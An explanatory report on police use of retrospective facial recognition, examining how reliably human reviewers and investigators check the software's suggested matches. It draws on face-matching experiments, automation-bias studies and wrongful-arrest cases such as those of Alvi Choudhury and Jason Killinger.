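The Home Office responded to the test by pointing out that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both check every possible match. It said that police were confident these practices "protect the public from the identified bias", and that forces had reissued their training and guidance. The laboratory measured only the software, so it did not test whether the checks provide this protection.

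Reviewers can reduce the number of false matches without making the risk equal across groups. Suppose the software returns a wrong person in 10 of every 1,000 searches for one group and 40 of every 1,000 for another. If reviewers reject 80% of the wrong faces in both groups, 2 remain in the first group and 8 in the second. Far fewer innocent people come under suspicion, but the second group's risk is still four times the first's. To remove the difference, reviewers would have to reject 95% of the wrong faces in the second group while still rejecting 80% in the first.

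Reviewers may well do the opposite. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people are, on average, worse at recognising faces from other ethnic groups than from their own, a pattern they call the own-race effect. It also appears when people compare two photographs side by side and don't have to remember either. The usual explanation is that people have had less practice with faces from other groups. Most British police officers are white, so many reviewers may find it hardest to reject false matches in the groups for which the software produces the most. If they rejected only 70% of the second group's wrong faces, 12 would remain, and that group's risk would be six times the first group's.

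An experiment could test the Home Office's claim directly by giving trained operators real candidate lists for people whose identity is known, including many lists without the right person. Researchers would compare how often operators accepted a wrong face from each group, and check whether the operator's own ethnicity made a difference. The operators should not know which searches were part of the test, because they might take more care than usual if they did.

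Police records could show whether the same thing happens in practice. For each group, an auditor would count the suggested matches that reviewers passed to investigators and calculate the share that investigators later ruled out. The count would have to include matches to people whom police questioned but did not arrest. The government asked the police inspectorate to examine whether the bias had affected anyone, but incomplete records would make that hard to establish. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch said after the inspection that police were not logging their use of retrospective searches, so people could become suspects without knowing why.

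## How well people can check a suggested match

The Home Office says that trained operators and investigators protect the public from the software's false matches. Whether they can depends first on how well anyone can compare two strangers' faces, and this comparison is harder than most people expect.

### Why strangers' faces are hard to compare

People can recognise a friend in a bad photograph because they have already seen that face in many lights and from many angles. With a stranger, they have only the pictures in front of them. The 2015 paper *Face matching in a long task* explains that a change in lighting, expression or viewpoint can make one face look quite different. The viewer therefore has to decide whether the differences between two pictures mean that they show different people.

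Psychologists usually test face matching by showing people two photographs side by side and asking whether they show the same person, so nobody has to remember a face. Even with good photographs taken on the same day, people get 10% to 20% of pairs wrong. They make more errors with ordinary pictures. The Kent Face Matching Test pairs a passport-style photograph with a student ID picture, taken about nine months apart on average. Merino and colleagues report that 60 untrained people got 66% of its pairs right, when guessing would give 50%.

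### Passport officers

Much of the evidence on professionals comes from the psychologist David White's tests of Australian Passport Office staff. For *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues sent students to the desks of 30 officers in Sydney. Each officer had ten seconds to decide whether a photograph on a screen showed the student standing there. The officers rejected 6% of the correct photographs and accepted 14% of the wrong ones. The task was easier than real passport work because the correct photographs were only days old and each wrong one came from a pool of just 17 students.

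The officers did no better than the public on a standard test of face matching, scoring 79% against 81%. They averaged more than eight years in the job, but those with longer service were no more accurate. Nearly all the officers had taken a short course on comparing faces part by part. White and his co-authors suggest that officers don't learn from experience because they rarely find out whether they were right. Police reviewers may have the same problem. Jennifer Coulson, who picked out Robert Williams, heard nothing back from the Detroit police.

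A second experiment came closer to a police search. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues used an earlier version of the Cognitec software behind Britain's national search. For each probe, the software picked the eight most similar faces from more than a million passport photographs. In half the lists, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an older photograph of the person in the probe. Participants had 18 seconds to pick a face or say that none matched.

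The 24 ordinary passport officers were right on 48.1% of the lists, and the 48 untrained people were right on 47.6%. Each list had nine possible answers, so both groups did far better than chance, but they were still wrong on more than half of the lists. White later wrote in *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers can prevent costly mistakes* (Route Fifty, 2018) that the average person in this research chose a wrong face 40% of the time.

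Seven specialist examiners, who compare faces in suspected fraud cases, were right on 69.1% of the lists. They missed as many true matches as the other groups but chose the wrong person much less often. In a police search, that error puts an innocent person under suspicion. The sample was small, however, and the experiment could not show whether the examiners did better because of training or because people with a talent for the work had stayed in it. Individual passport staff scored from 20% to 85%.

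Participants in the experiment were right more often on the lists for non-white people (52.3%) than on those for white people (48.1%). Earlier research had led White and colleagues to expect the reverse, though they had not planned this comparison. They suggest that the software found closer look-alikes for white people because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white. If so, the racial make-up of a gallery can outweigh the own-race effect.

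### Examiners and super-recognisers

Specialists did better than students in a 2018 comparison of people and software. The organisers chose very difficult pairs of photographs and asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how likely each pair was to show the same person. Students made errors on more than 30% of the pairs and professional face identifiers on fewer than 10%, according to Route Fifty. The professionals included examiners who write reports for courts and staff who make quicker decisions, such as in visa checks.

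The controls included 53 fingerprint examiners, according to UNSW (2018), the Australian university where White works. The face examiners outperformed them too, so general experience of forensic comparison does not seem to be enough to match faces as accurately. Face examiners train themselves to compare faces feature by feature instead of judging them by overall impression. They also have an advantage when faces are partly covered. Noyes (2025), in *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage*, tested 61 examiners and 39 professional teams on 20 pairs in which one face wore a mask, and both groups did better than the controls.

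Some people, whom psychologists call super-recognisers, are unusually good at recognising faces without any training. The Metropolitan Police has used similar people to identify faces. As a group, super-recognisers outperform ordinary people, but the label doesn't guarantee that someone is good at checking a suggested match. *Unfamiliar face matching in the applied context* (McCaffery, 2016) notes that studies have not consistently found that people who are good at recognising faces are also good at matching strangers' faces. A force would do better to test its reviewers on real candidate lists than to rely on their length of service or reputation for remembering faces.

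The best algorithm in the 2018 comparison was about as accurate as the best people, and combining a person's judgement with the software's gave the best results. In that experiment, people and software judged the same pairs independently. A police reviewer sees only the faces that the software has already picked out as similar, so the reviewer and the software are more likely to make the same mistake.

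### Long lists and better software

British police can get up to 50 faces from a national search, and Coulson had two lists of 243. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, tested how list length affects the person checking it. In one experiment, Australian government face examiners worked through lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces. With 100 faces, both experienced and inexperienced people chose more wrong faces, found fewer right ones, took longer and felt less confident.

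Correct answers tended to come quickly. When people searched a list and found no match, they often seemed to guess. A longer list is more likely to include the offender, but it also gives a tired or unsure reviewer more strangers to choose from, so police who use long lists to avoid missing the offender could do harm.

More accurate software can make the reviewer's job harder. Argueta and colleagues describe work by Clothier and colleagues comparing lists from older algorithms with lists from newer deep-learning ones. People using the newer lists were less likely to pick the right person when that person was there, and less likely to reject everyone when the person was absent. A better algorithm fills the rest of the list with closer look-alikes. Britain's planned replacement for the Cognitec software may therefore return fewer innocent people but make each one harder to rule out.

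### An experiment with the software's own mistakes

In October 2026, Edakoth and colleagues published an experiment on the false matches that reviewers are supposed to catch. They ran four commercial algorithms on clear, front-facing photographs of about 2,000 people, which gave nearly nine million comparisons, and collected the pairs of different people that each algorithm scored as most alike. They sorted these pairs into three bands by how strict a threshold they would pass. The loosest band held pairs that would pass a threshold allowing one false match in 1,000 comparisons but fail one allowing one in 10,000. The strictest held pairs that would pass at one in 100,000 but fail at one in a million.

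The reviewers were 801 volunteers with no training in comparing faces. Each rated 12 pairs from one algorithm, nine false matches and three true pairs, on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. They had no time limit, and nobody told them what the software had decided. The researchers counted "not sure" as "different".

Even without training, reviewers rejected most of the false matches. They accepted 8.5% in the loosest band, about 10% in the middle band (implied by the published figures) and 21% in the strictest band, where the false matches were most convincing. They recognised 67% of the true pairs and rejected the rest.

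The researchers summarise these results with a measure called d′, which shows how well reviewers can tell the two kinds of pair apart:

d′ = z(share of true pairs accepted) − z(share of false matches accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, and a d′ of 0 means the reviewers are guessing. The d′ was 1.81 in the loosest band and 1.24 in the strictest. It is about 1.7 on a standard test whose designers relied on human judgement to choose difficult final pairs, so the strictest band was harder than that test.

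A stricter threshold still protects innocent people. In ten million comparisons between different people, a threshold that allows one false match per 1,000 comparisons produces 10,000 false matches, and reviewers who accept 8.5% of them would pass on about 850. A threshold of one in 100,000 produces only 100, and reviewers who accept 21% of them would pass on 21. Reviewers accept a larger share at the stricter threshold because the software has already removed the easy cases.

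Reviewers accepted false matches from some of the four algorithms more often than from others. In the strictest band, the published figures imply that they accepted about one in six false matches from the best two algorithms and 29% from the worst. The four had similar error rates, so a police force could not have learned of this difference from an ordinary accuracy test. However, each algorithm supplied only three pairs to each band, and one pair of unusually similar faces could account for much of the gap.

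### What a reviewer's judgement adds

These results make it possible to estimate how much a reviewer's "same person" should raise the chance that a suggested face is the right one. In the strictest band, reviewers said "same" to 67% of true pairs and 21% of false ones:

0.67 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 3.2

By Bayes' rule, a reviewer's decision to accept a face multiplies the odds that it is right by about 3.2. In the earlier invented example of a system that always returns a list, the top face was right 45% of the time. Out of 1,000 top faces, the reviewer accepts about 302 of the 450 right ones and 116 of the 550 wrong ones, so an accepted face has about a 72% chance of being right. More than a quarter of the people passed to investigators would be innocent, and the reviewer would have discarded 148 correct matches.

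The result depends heavily on the starting probability. A candidate with a 5% chance of being the offender would rise only to about 14%. If the wrong faces were as easy to reject as those in the loosest band, the odds would be multiplied by about 7.9, and a 45% chance would become 87%.

The calculation assumes that police reviewers perform like the volunteers, that they work with equally clear pictures, and that the wrong faces they see resemble those in the strictest band. Trained examiners would probably do better. The researchers also chose the lowest-scoring true pairs above their strictest threshold, and typical true pairs should be easier to recognise. But three-quarters of the pairs in the experiment were false, which may have made the volunteers more likely to answer "different".

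Suggested matches from a national gallery of faces are likely to be harder to check, because the closest wrong face will usually have a higher similarity score than any false match in the experiment. Edakoth and colleagues expect people to make more mistakes on these higher-scoring faces.

If a second reviewer's mistakes were unrelated to the first's, two judgements of "same" would multiply the odds of a correct match by about 10, raising the probability from 45% to 89%. The real figure would be lower because a look-alike who fools one person is more likely than most to fool the next.

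### When the picture is poor

A CCTV still often has far less detail than the photographs in these tests. In 2025, Merino and colleagues, who include Michael King, the expert in the Williams case, measured how well people compare faces as image detail decreases. They showed 320 pairs of police mugshots to 100 untrained students and university staff. One picture in each pair was sharp, and the other was reduced to between 5 and 30 pixels from eye to eye. They chose pairs that were difficult for an algorithm, like those a candidate list would contain, and gave people 15 seconds for each.

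| Pixels between the eyes | Same-person pairs judged correctly | Different-person pairs judged correctly | Average certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 64.1% | 68.2% | 79.3% |
| 20 | 63.3% | 63.5% | 78.5% |
| 15 | 54.3% | 62.5% | 78.0% |
| 10 | 44.0% | 57.4% | 77.0% |
| 5 | 29.0% | 42.7% | 70.7% |

The last column shows people's average certainty, counting a plain yes or no as 100%, a "probably" as 50% and "unsure" as zero. Overall accuracy fell from 66.2% at 30 pixels to 50.7% at 10 pixels, but certainty barely changed. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether a match from a coarse picture is right. "Unsure" seems to have counted as a wrong answer, which would explain how scores could fall below the 50% expected from guessing.

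The probe image in the Williams case had 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. At 20 pixels, people accepted 63.3% of true pairs and at most 36.5% of false ones. If we count "unsure" answers on false pairs as acceptances, a judgement of "same person" would multiply the odds of a match by only about 1.7 and raise a 45% chance to 59%. At 10 pixels the multiplier would be close to 1, so the reviewer's opinion would add almost nothing. The true multipliers are somewhat higher, because some answers were "unsure".

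An openly available algorithm, ArcFace, judged at least 95% of the same pairs correctly at every resolution from 30 down to 10 pixels. This does not show that police could trust it with a low-resolution still, because the researchers set it to allow one false match in 10,000 comparisons, which would produce about 1,900 false matches in a search of 19 million photographs. They also reduced only the resolution, whereas real stills may be blurred, badly lit and taken from above.

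Trained examiners are also less accurate when the pictures are poor. Merino and colleagues describe an experiment by Norell and colleagues in which 17 forensic experts compared studio photographs with surveillance images. Their accuracy fell from at least 94% on the best images to between 45% and 54% on the worst. In another study, by Keval and Sasse, people who viewed low-quality CCTV stills said that they could not make out the features inside the face, particularly on darker skin, and relied on its outer features instead. A hat or a new haircut can easily mislead someone who compares faces this way.

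### The man ranked 32nd

In the South Wales stalking case, the person who reported being stalked gave police a picture of the suspect. The software gave the man it ranked 32nd a score of only 37.3%. *Mirren settles unlawful arrest claim against the Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, by One Pump Court, the barristers' chambers that represented him, gives these details and puts a reasonable score at 70%. A threshold of 70% would have kept him off the list. The chambers calls 37.3% a "probability score", but it is presumably a similarity score.

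The operator passed him on as a possible match. Officers went to his home, arrested and handcuffed him, searched his property and car, and downloaded data from his devices. They also ran immigration checks, although he is British. About 13 hours into his detention, his solicitor asked to see the suspect's picture and saw at once that it showed someone else, and the police then agreed.

His lawyers offered to settle for damages for false imprisonment, assault and the searches. They also sought aggravated damages for the racial elements of the arrest and for the force's breach of its own facial recognition policies. South Wales Police accepted the offer. In Swansea Bay News' *Watchdog gives high marks to South Wales Police over facial recognition use*, Chief Superintendent Tim Morgan says there have been no wrongful arrests and no false alerts for several years. His mention of alerts suggests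 he meant only live cameras.

Automation bias probably does not explain the operator's choice, because the software had ranked 31 other faces higher. The limits of human perception do not fully explain it either, if the solicitor could reject the match at a glance. She had her client in front of her and a reason to look for differences, while the operator was searching a long list for someone who resembled the suspect. The choice would fit the guessing that Heyer and colleagues observed after a failed search, but the chambers' account does not explain why the operator chose this man.

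## Why officers accept a suggested match

In the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, volunteers accepted about a fifth of the most convincing false matches, although nobody had told them what the software had decided. A police detective, by contrast, usually receives a lead with a name attached and knows that both the software and a reviewer picked that person. This knowledge can cause automation bias, which adds to the errors people would make anyway.

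### Two forms of automation bias

Officers may act on a wrong match, for example by accepting a face they would have rejected on their own. They may also stop looking for evidence against the match, such as an alibi. Either error can happen without the other. A detective may personally think two faces look alike and still not check where the suspect was that day.

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes automation bias as relying so heavily on a technology's output that it replaces the examiner's judgement instead of adding to it. The paper cites a study of professional fingerprint examiners, who, like users of facial recognition, work from ranked lists of candidates. When researchers secretly shuffled the lists, the examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often declared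 it a match, whether or not it was one.

There is less research on the failure to look for more evidence. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) mentions a medical experiment in which people with an automated aid searched X-rays less thoroughly when they were short of time. Face-matching experiments rarely measure this, because participants have only the two pictures to examine.

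### What a verdict does to a comparison

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers in Maryland to judge whether each of 12 difficult pairs of faces showed the same person. Some volunteers saw only the faces, while others also saw a label reading "same person" or "different people", which they were told came from a computer or from another person. Different volunteers saw the same pair with different labels, so the researchers could separate the label's effect from the difficulty of the faces.

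| Label shown with the pair | False matches accepted | True matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The label might have worked by distracting people from the faces. To test this, the researchers compared d′, the measure of how well people tell true pairs from false ones, with a second measure called the criterion:

c = −[z(share of true pairs accepted) + z(share of false matches accepted)] ÷ 2

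The criterion measures how alike two faces must look before someone calls them the same person, so a higher value means a stricter reviewer. It was 0.27 when the label said "different people", 0.16 with no label and 0.05 when the label said "same person". The differences in d′, which measures how well people distinguish matching faces from non-matching ones, were small enough to be chance. People seem to have studied the faces equally carefully in each case but required less likeness when the label said "same person".

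The label's effect is modest. Of every 25 false matches that people accepted with a "same person" label, they would have accepted about 19 without it. In the earlier example of a top face with a 45% chance of being right, a reviewer's agreement would raise that chance to about 75% with no label and 70% with one. However, the labels were wrong half the time and nobody had told the volunteers to expect an accurate system, so officers who trust their software may defer to it more.

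The labels had the same effect whether volunteers thought they came from a computer or a person, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify someone than a computer's. What looks like deference to a machine may therefore partly be a tendency to accept any earlier answer.

*Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) found larger effects. In each of three experiments, 30 University of Kent students judged 210 pairs of faces. All but 15 pairs showed the same person, as at a passport gate, where impostors are rare. In the first two experiments, an on-screen label gave the correct answer for 60% of pairs, the wrong answer for 20% and "unresolved" for the rest.

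One group of students was told to ignore the labels. They correctly rejected 69% of the different-person pairs when the label was right and 61% when the pair was wrongly marked "same". Another group was told to check each pair carefully because some labels were wrong. Their accuracy on different-person pairs was 70% with a right label, 69% with an "unresolved" label and 48% with a wrong one.

In the last experiment, the researchers built up trust by showing no wrong labels for the first two-thirds of the task and giving feedback during the first third. Once wrong labels appeared, accuracy on different-person pairs was 39 percentage points lower with a wrong label than with a right one. This figure is imprecise because each of the 30 students saw only one different-person pair wrongly labelled "same". But a detective whose earlier matches all seemed correct would be in a similar position to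 the students.

### Giving up a correct answer

In most of these experiments, people saw the system's verdict and the faces together, so nobody can know what a given person would have decided alone. Hua and colleagues solved this by asking 129 people for their own answers first. Each pair of faces stayed on the screen for two, five or ten seconds. Participants then saw the verdict of a simulated system, which they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and could change their answers.

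The system's help raised participants' accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. But on the pairs that the system got wrong, participants abandoned a correct answer in 138 of 774 judgements. They did so in a third of the judgements they had called a guess, but in only 7% of those they had called definite. The faces were no longer visible when participants could change their answers, so they could not look again, as a detective could.

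People seem to be swayed more by an algorithm's answer when they are uncertain. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that the answer had more influence when masks hid part of the face. A blurred CCTV still or a cap shading the face might have the same effect, although masks are not a direct test of this.

In five experiments, Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, found that a simulated facial recognition system made people more accurate, but never as accurate as the system alone. Participants often missed the system's mistakes, even on pairs that more than 89% of people judge correctly without help. They also overruled many of its correct answers, which obedience to the system cannot explain.

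Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, found that people who trusted the system more gained more from it. In some of the data they analysed, the system was right on 97.6% of pairs, so deferring to it was a good strategy. But if the top face in a police search is right only 45% of the time, an officer who always defers will be wrong more often than right.

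### Scores, lists and a criminal record

Police reviewers normally see a ranked list, often with scores, rather than a "same person" label. Stewart and Kukucka tested the effect of scores in a mock police search with 149 people recruited online. Each participant saw a real surveillance picture of a suspect beside three candidates, all presumably innocent. The researchers had randomly assigned the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84.

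Participants rated the face with the top score as more similar to the suspect than the face with the lowest score, by an average of 4.21 to 3.20 on a seven-point scale. But the scores did not affect whom they chose. Among the 110 who picked someone, the face with each score received about a third of the choices. Nearly three-quarters of all participants picked an innocent person, and automation bias does not seem to have determined which one.

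Invented background details had a stronger effect. In a second search, the researchers described one candidate as having committed similar crimes, one as having been in prison at the time of the crime, and one as having served in the US Coast Guard, assigning these descriptions at random. Of the 84 people who chose someone, 51% picked the man described as having committed similar crimes. Another 26% picked the man described as being in prison, who could not have committed the crime. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some people noticed the word "incarcerated" but missed the dates. Most participants did badly on a later test of what they had read.

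The two tests also used faces of different races, white in the scores test and black in the background test. Most participants were white and may have found the black faces harder to compare, which could explain why the background mattered more. Either way, British police search custody images, so a reviewer may assume that every candidate has a criminal past, although many people in the database were never charged.

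Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, also found no clear effect of scores on choices. They copied the layout of the Italian police system, which returns 50 faces with a similarity percentage for each, and tested 180 untrained people. When faces appeared one at a time and the target was absent, people picked a wrong face from 24% of lists without percentages and 44% of lists with them. But each group had only 20 people, the percentages made no such difference when several faces appeared together, and the differences overall could be due to chance.

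Deference to the software's ranking is therefore a weak explanation for a reviewer's choice from a long list. In both the Williams and South Wales cases, the reviewer passed over higher-ranked faces. The detective, however, receives a single name backed by a report. This is much closer to a "same person" label, and the experiments suggest that labels influence people more than scores do.

How the algorithm's result is reported may also matter. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) showed people either an algorithm's similarity score or only its verdict. Both groups were equally accurate, but those who saw only the verdict were more inclined to answer "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. The report that Detroit police received about Robert Williams had no score.

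### Do warnings, training or talent help?

Police forces rely on warnings that a match is only a lead. Fysh and Bindemann's students also knew that some labels were wrong, but many still accepted them. In Naser and colleagues' experiment, telling people to ignore the percentages did not improve their choices. In the one-at-a-time layout, people given this instruction compared more faces side by side with the target but were no more accurate.

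Telling people how accurate the system is does not reliably help either. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) showed 94 people verdicts from one algorithm that was right about 93% of the time. The researchers described it as 95% accurate, described it as 70% accurate, or gave no figure. People improved most when they had no figure. In all the study's experiments, they often failed to reject wrong verdicts. Adding similarity ratings made people more certain but no better at catching the algorithm's mistakes.

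Skill at recognising faces may not protect people from being swayed by someone else's judgement. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025) showed 195 people CCTV-style videos and then a face, sometimes with a statement that someone else had already judged whether the two matched. The statement influenced their decisions, and people with better face recognition were no less influenced than others. Only one participant qualified as a super-recogniser, so the study provides little evidence about the people police might select for this work.

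None of these experiments tested whether training police reviewers reduces automation bias. Stewart and Kukucka report that in the only study to compare forensic experts with novices directly, experienced crime scene investigators were as biased at a mock crime scene as students were. They also cite evidence that professional face examiners are more cautious about declaring a match, which would protect some innocent people even if the bias remained.

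### Rival explanations

An officer may accept a wrong match without deferring to the software. The simplest alternative explanation is that the two faces look alike to the officer. If so, colleagues who had never heard of the match would make the same mistake with the same pictures. In the experiment by White and colleagues, passport officers chose wrongly on about half of their lists although the software had not told them which face to choose, so such errors can occur without deference.

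Officers may also settle on the first plausible suspect because of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. If so, an anonymous tip would mislead them as easily as a computer match, and they would explain away whatever did not fit. In *What happened and what proves you wrong*, Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026) gave 293 current and future German police officers the file of a real wrongful conviction. They asked some to reconstruct events from the evidence instead of concentrating on the suspect, and others to look for facts that would disprove their theory. Neither instruction appears to have changed how guilty the officers thought the innocent man was.

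If workload is the cause, mistakes should become more common when officers are rushed. The evidence is mixed. Hua and colleagues found that people changed their answers more often when they had two seconds to view the faces than when they had ten, but they did not accept significantly more of the system's errors. The system made only two mistakes in each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference. Even ten seconds is far less time than a detective normally has.

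Pressure to clear cases should make officers skip checks whenever an arrest would count as a success, whatever the source of the lead. The experiments cannot test this because they offered no reward for solving a crime. A Washington Post investigation found 23 American police departments with detailed enough records, and in 15 of them officers had arrested people identified by facial recognition without any independent evidence, according to Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics*. This could reflect deference, pressure or ordinary careless policing. Researchers would have to check how often the same departments made arrests on an uncorroborated tip to distinguish between these explanations.

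Responsibility may also be so divided that each person assumes someone else has checked the match. A mistake would then go unnoticed until one person saw all the evidence together. The Williams case fits this pattern, since the error became obvious only when investigators sat across a table from him with the picture.

### Alvi Choudhury

On 8 January 2026, police handcuffed Alvi Choudhury, 26, while he was working at the Southampton house where he lives with his parents. They arrested him for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that he offered the officers evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the crime. The police took him into custody anyway and held him for almost ten hours, releasing him at 2am.

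Thames Valley Police had searched the national database with CCTV footage of the burglar, and the software returned Choudhury's custody image from 2021. Choudhury says he and the burglar shared only curly hair. Unlike Choudhury, the man in the footage had no beard. He looked about 18 and had lighter skin, a bigger nose and smaller lips.

Thames Valley Police apologised for Choudhury's distress but denied that his arrest was unlawful. The force said the arrest was based on the investigating officers' "own visual assessment" after the facial recognition match, and that racial profiling had played no part. It had also told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". An officer nevertheless saw no need to raise the case for wider learning, because the force was already reviewing its use of the technology at a strategic level.

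The officers' visual assessment was not independent of the match, although the force presents it as a separate reason for the arrest. The software had selected Choudhury's photograph because it scored as similar to the burglar's face, so the officers were likely to see some likeness even if he was innocent. They also knew about the match when they compared the faces, and the experiments show that people accept a weaker likeness when they know this. Their judgement could still have exposed an obvious mistake, but their agreement with the software added much less evidence than a second witness or a fingerprint would have.

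If Choudhury's custody image resembled the picture of the burglar, the officers could have made an honest mistake without deferring to the software. The custody image was more than four years old and showed him in his early twenties, so he may have looked more like the burglar in it than he did in person. His solicitor, Gould, argues in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that nobody allowed for Choudhury's ageing and that the officers saw little more than two Asian men. The public accounts do not include the two pictures side by side.

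A perceptual mistake does not explain why nobody checked Choudhury's alibi before arresting him. He had no convictions and lived far from the crime, which gave police a reason to ask where he had been, though it did not prove his innocence. Workload does not obviously explain the omission either, since calling his employer would have taken less time than arresting him, holding him overnight and travelling to interview him. However, the work was split between Thames Valley Police, which requested the arrest, and Hampshire Police, which carried it out.

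This division also helps to explain the ten hours. The Hampshire officers were acting on another force's investigation and may have assumed that it had done the checking. Choudhury says that officers at the station laughed when he asked whether the picture looked like him. He also says that the Thames Valley officers who came to interview him told him they had compared the footage with his picture and knew he was not the burglar. It is unclear whether they used the old photograph or a new one. If they used the old one, the original match was probably easy to reject, and the difficulty of comparing faces is a weaker explanation for why officers accepted it.

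Choudhury is claiming damages from Thames Valley Police. According to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*, the claim covers false imprisonment, data protection, equality law and the right to private life. The case could reveal what the investigating officers saw and when, which is needed to tell whether they deferred to the suggested match or made an honest mistake.

### Jason Killinger

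Perceptual error is a much less likely explanation for the arrest of Jason Killinger. In September 2023, security staff stopped him as he was leaving the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada. The casino's facial recognition system had matched him to a man the casino had banned for falling asleep on the premises. The staff called the police, and a new officer, Richard Jager, arrested Killinger for trespassing.

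Killinger was carrying several identity documents, including a Nevada driving licence that met the federal Real ID standard and had his photograph on it. The name on them was not the banned man's. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that Jager phoned a supervisor, Sergeant Carl DeSantis, about the conflict between the documents and the match. DeSantis told him to arrest Killinger so that police could confirm his identity from his fingerprints. Jager said he suspected that Killinger was conspiring with someone at the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues licences.

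Jager examined strong evidence against the match and explained it away, which is consistent with confirmation bias. But he also trusted a casino's software over a government document, and local reporting suggests he had been told the software was 100% certain. His deference to the software is hard to separate from his attachment to the first suspect because both came from the same alert.

Little suggests that the officers were under pressure to solve a serious case, since the alleged offence was entering a casino. They may have accepted the match partly because responsibility was divided. The casino vouched for the match, the sergeant approved the arrest, and both officers could expect the fingerprints to correct any mistake. The arrest thus became a way to check the match, which the officers should have done beforehand.

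According to the amended complaint in Killinger's lawsuit, Jager testified on 22 January 2026 that he took full responsibility and that the arrest should never have happened. He said that an arrest based on facial recognition needed corroboration and that there had been none. He has since had training and says he would not make the same decision again.

Jager also testified that his department's custom was to accept matches from reputable businesses as identification, and he said he had made such arrests up to hundreds of times. The city's lawyers have said officers considered the casino's system "so reliable" that they asked for its help in identifying suspects. The department had no policy on the technology. In late March 2026 a federal judge, Miranda Du, allowed Killinger to add the city to the lawsuit over its training. Her ruling did not establish that the custom existed or that officers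 had made the thousands of unlawful arrests his lawyers allege. The casino had already settled with him.

If Jager described the custom correctly, the cause went beyond one officer's psychology. An officer who follows local practice and a sergeant's advice may arrest the wrong person without particularly trusting the software. Replacing that officer would not prevent the next mistake, because the department's custom is to accept the match.

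### How strong is the case for deference?

The experiments show that an earlier verdict can change how people judge faces, but not how often this happens in police work. Most participants were students or members of the public, and most tasks resembled passport checks. In Howard and colleagues' experiment, the label "same person" accounted for only about a quarter of the false matches that people accepted when they saw it. That share could be higher among officers who trust their software, or lower among trained examiners who have time to look carefully.

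Deference describes Killinger's case well if it includes deference to a supervisor and to department practice. In Choudhury's case, it is plausible but unproven. Officers could have made an honest mistake about two similar pictures, which then went uncorrected because neither force checked it against his alibi.

An experiment could help decide between these explanations. Researchers would show officers the burglary footage and the 2021 photograph among many other pairs, without saying which pairs the software had matched. If most officers thought the two images showed the same person, perceptual error would be enough to explain the original misjudgement. If most did not, but most of a second group did after being told of the match, knowing about the match would be the likely cause.

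Police could use a similar method in real cases. Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding the scores and shuffling the candidates until the reviewer has recorded a decision, then asking a second qualified person to judge the faces without knowing the first reviewer's decision. They also suggest adding faces of people who could not have committed the crime, so that picking one would be a known mistake. The second person would still see faces the software chose for their likeness, so this check could not replace evidence from outside the pictures.

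## How a photo lineup seems to confirm the match

When police have a facial recognition lead and a witness, they often show the witness a photo lineup. In the United States, it usually consists of six photographs, one of the suspect and five of other people, called fillers. If the witness picks the suspect, that choice is less independent of the software's match than it seems, because the software selected the suspect for looking like the offender and the witness is also judging by looks.

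### What a fair lineup assumes

Suppose police suspect a man of robbery because they found the stolen phone in his flat. If he is innocent, he has no particular reason to look like the robber. Fillers who fit the witness's description resemble the robber about as much as he does, so a witness who picks the wrong person has roughly a one in six chance of picking him. A guilty man should stand out to anyone who remembers his face, and this difference makes a pick useful evidence.

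When a suspect found by searching millions of photographs is innocent, he is in the lineup because he looks more like the offender than almost anyone else in the gallery. Police choose the fillers less strictly, so even a witness who remembers the offender well may pick the innocent suspect. Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University who studies eyewitness errors, says in The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) that police may in effect "trick" witnesses this way, and that "of course they're going to pick him."

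Another psychologist, Margaret Bull Kovera, made the same point about the Robert Williams lineup. A detective had taken the fillers from pictures the police had saved, and Kovera thought it highly probable that Williams looked more like the thief than any of them did. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), which the ACLU filed as an outside party in a later Detroit case, quotes her report.

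### The Notre Dame experiment

In July 2026, Argueta and colleagues published what they call the first test of whether the size of the gallery affects the lineup that follows. They recruited 104 people at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana, and each viewed six lineups.

Before each lineup, participants studied a police mugshot of a man who played the offender. They then had to correctly sort eight more photographs into those that showed him and those that did not before they could continue. After a short break they saw six photographs, one at a time, and said whether each showed the man they remembered.

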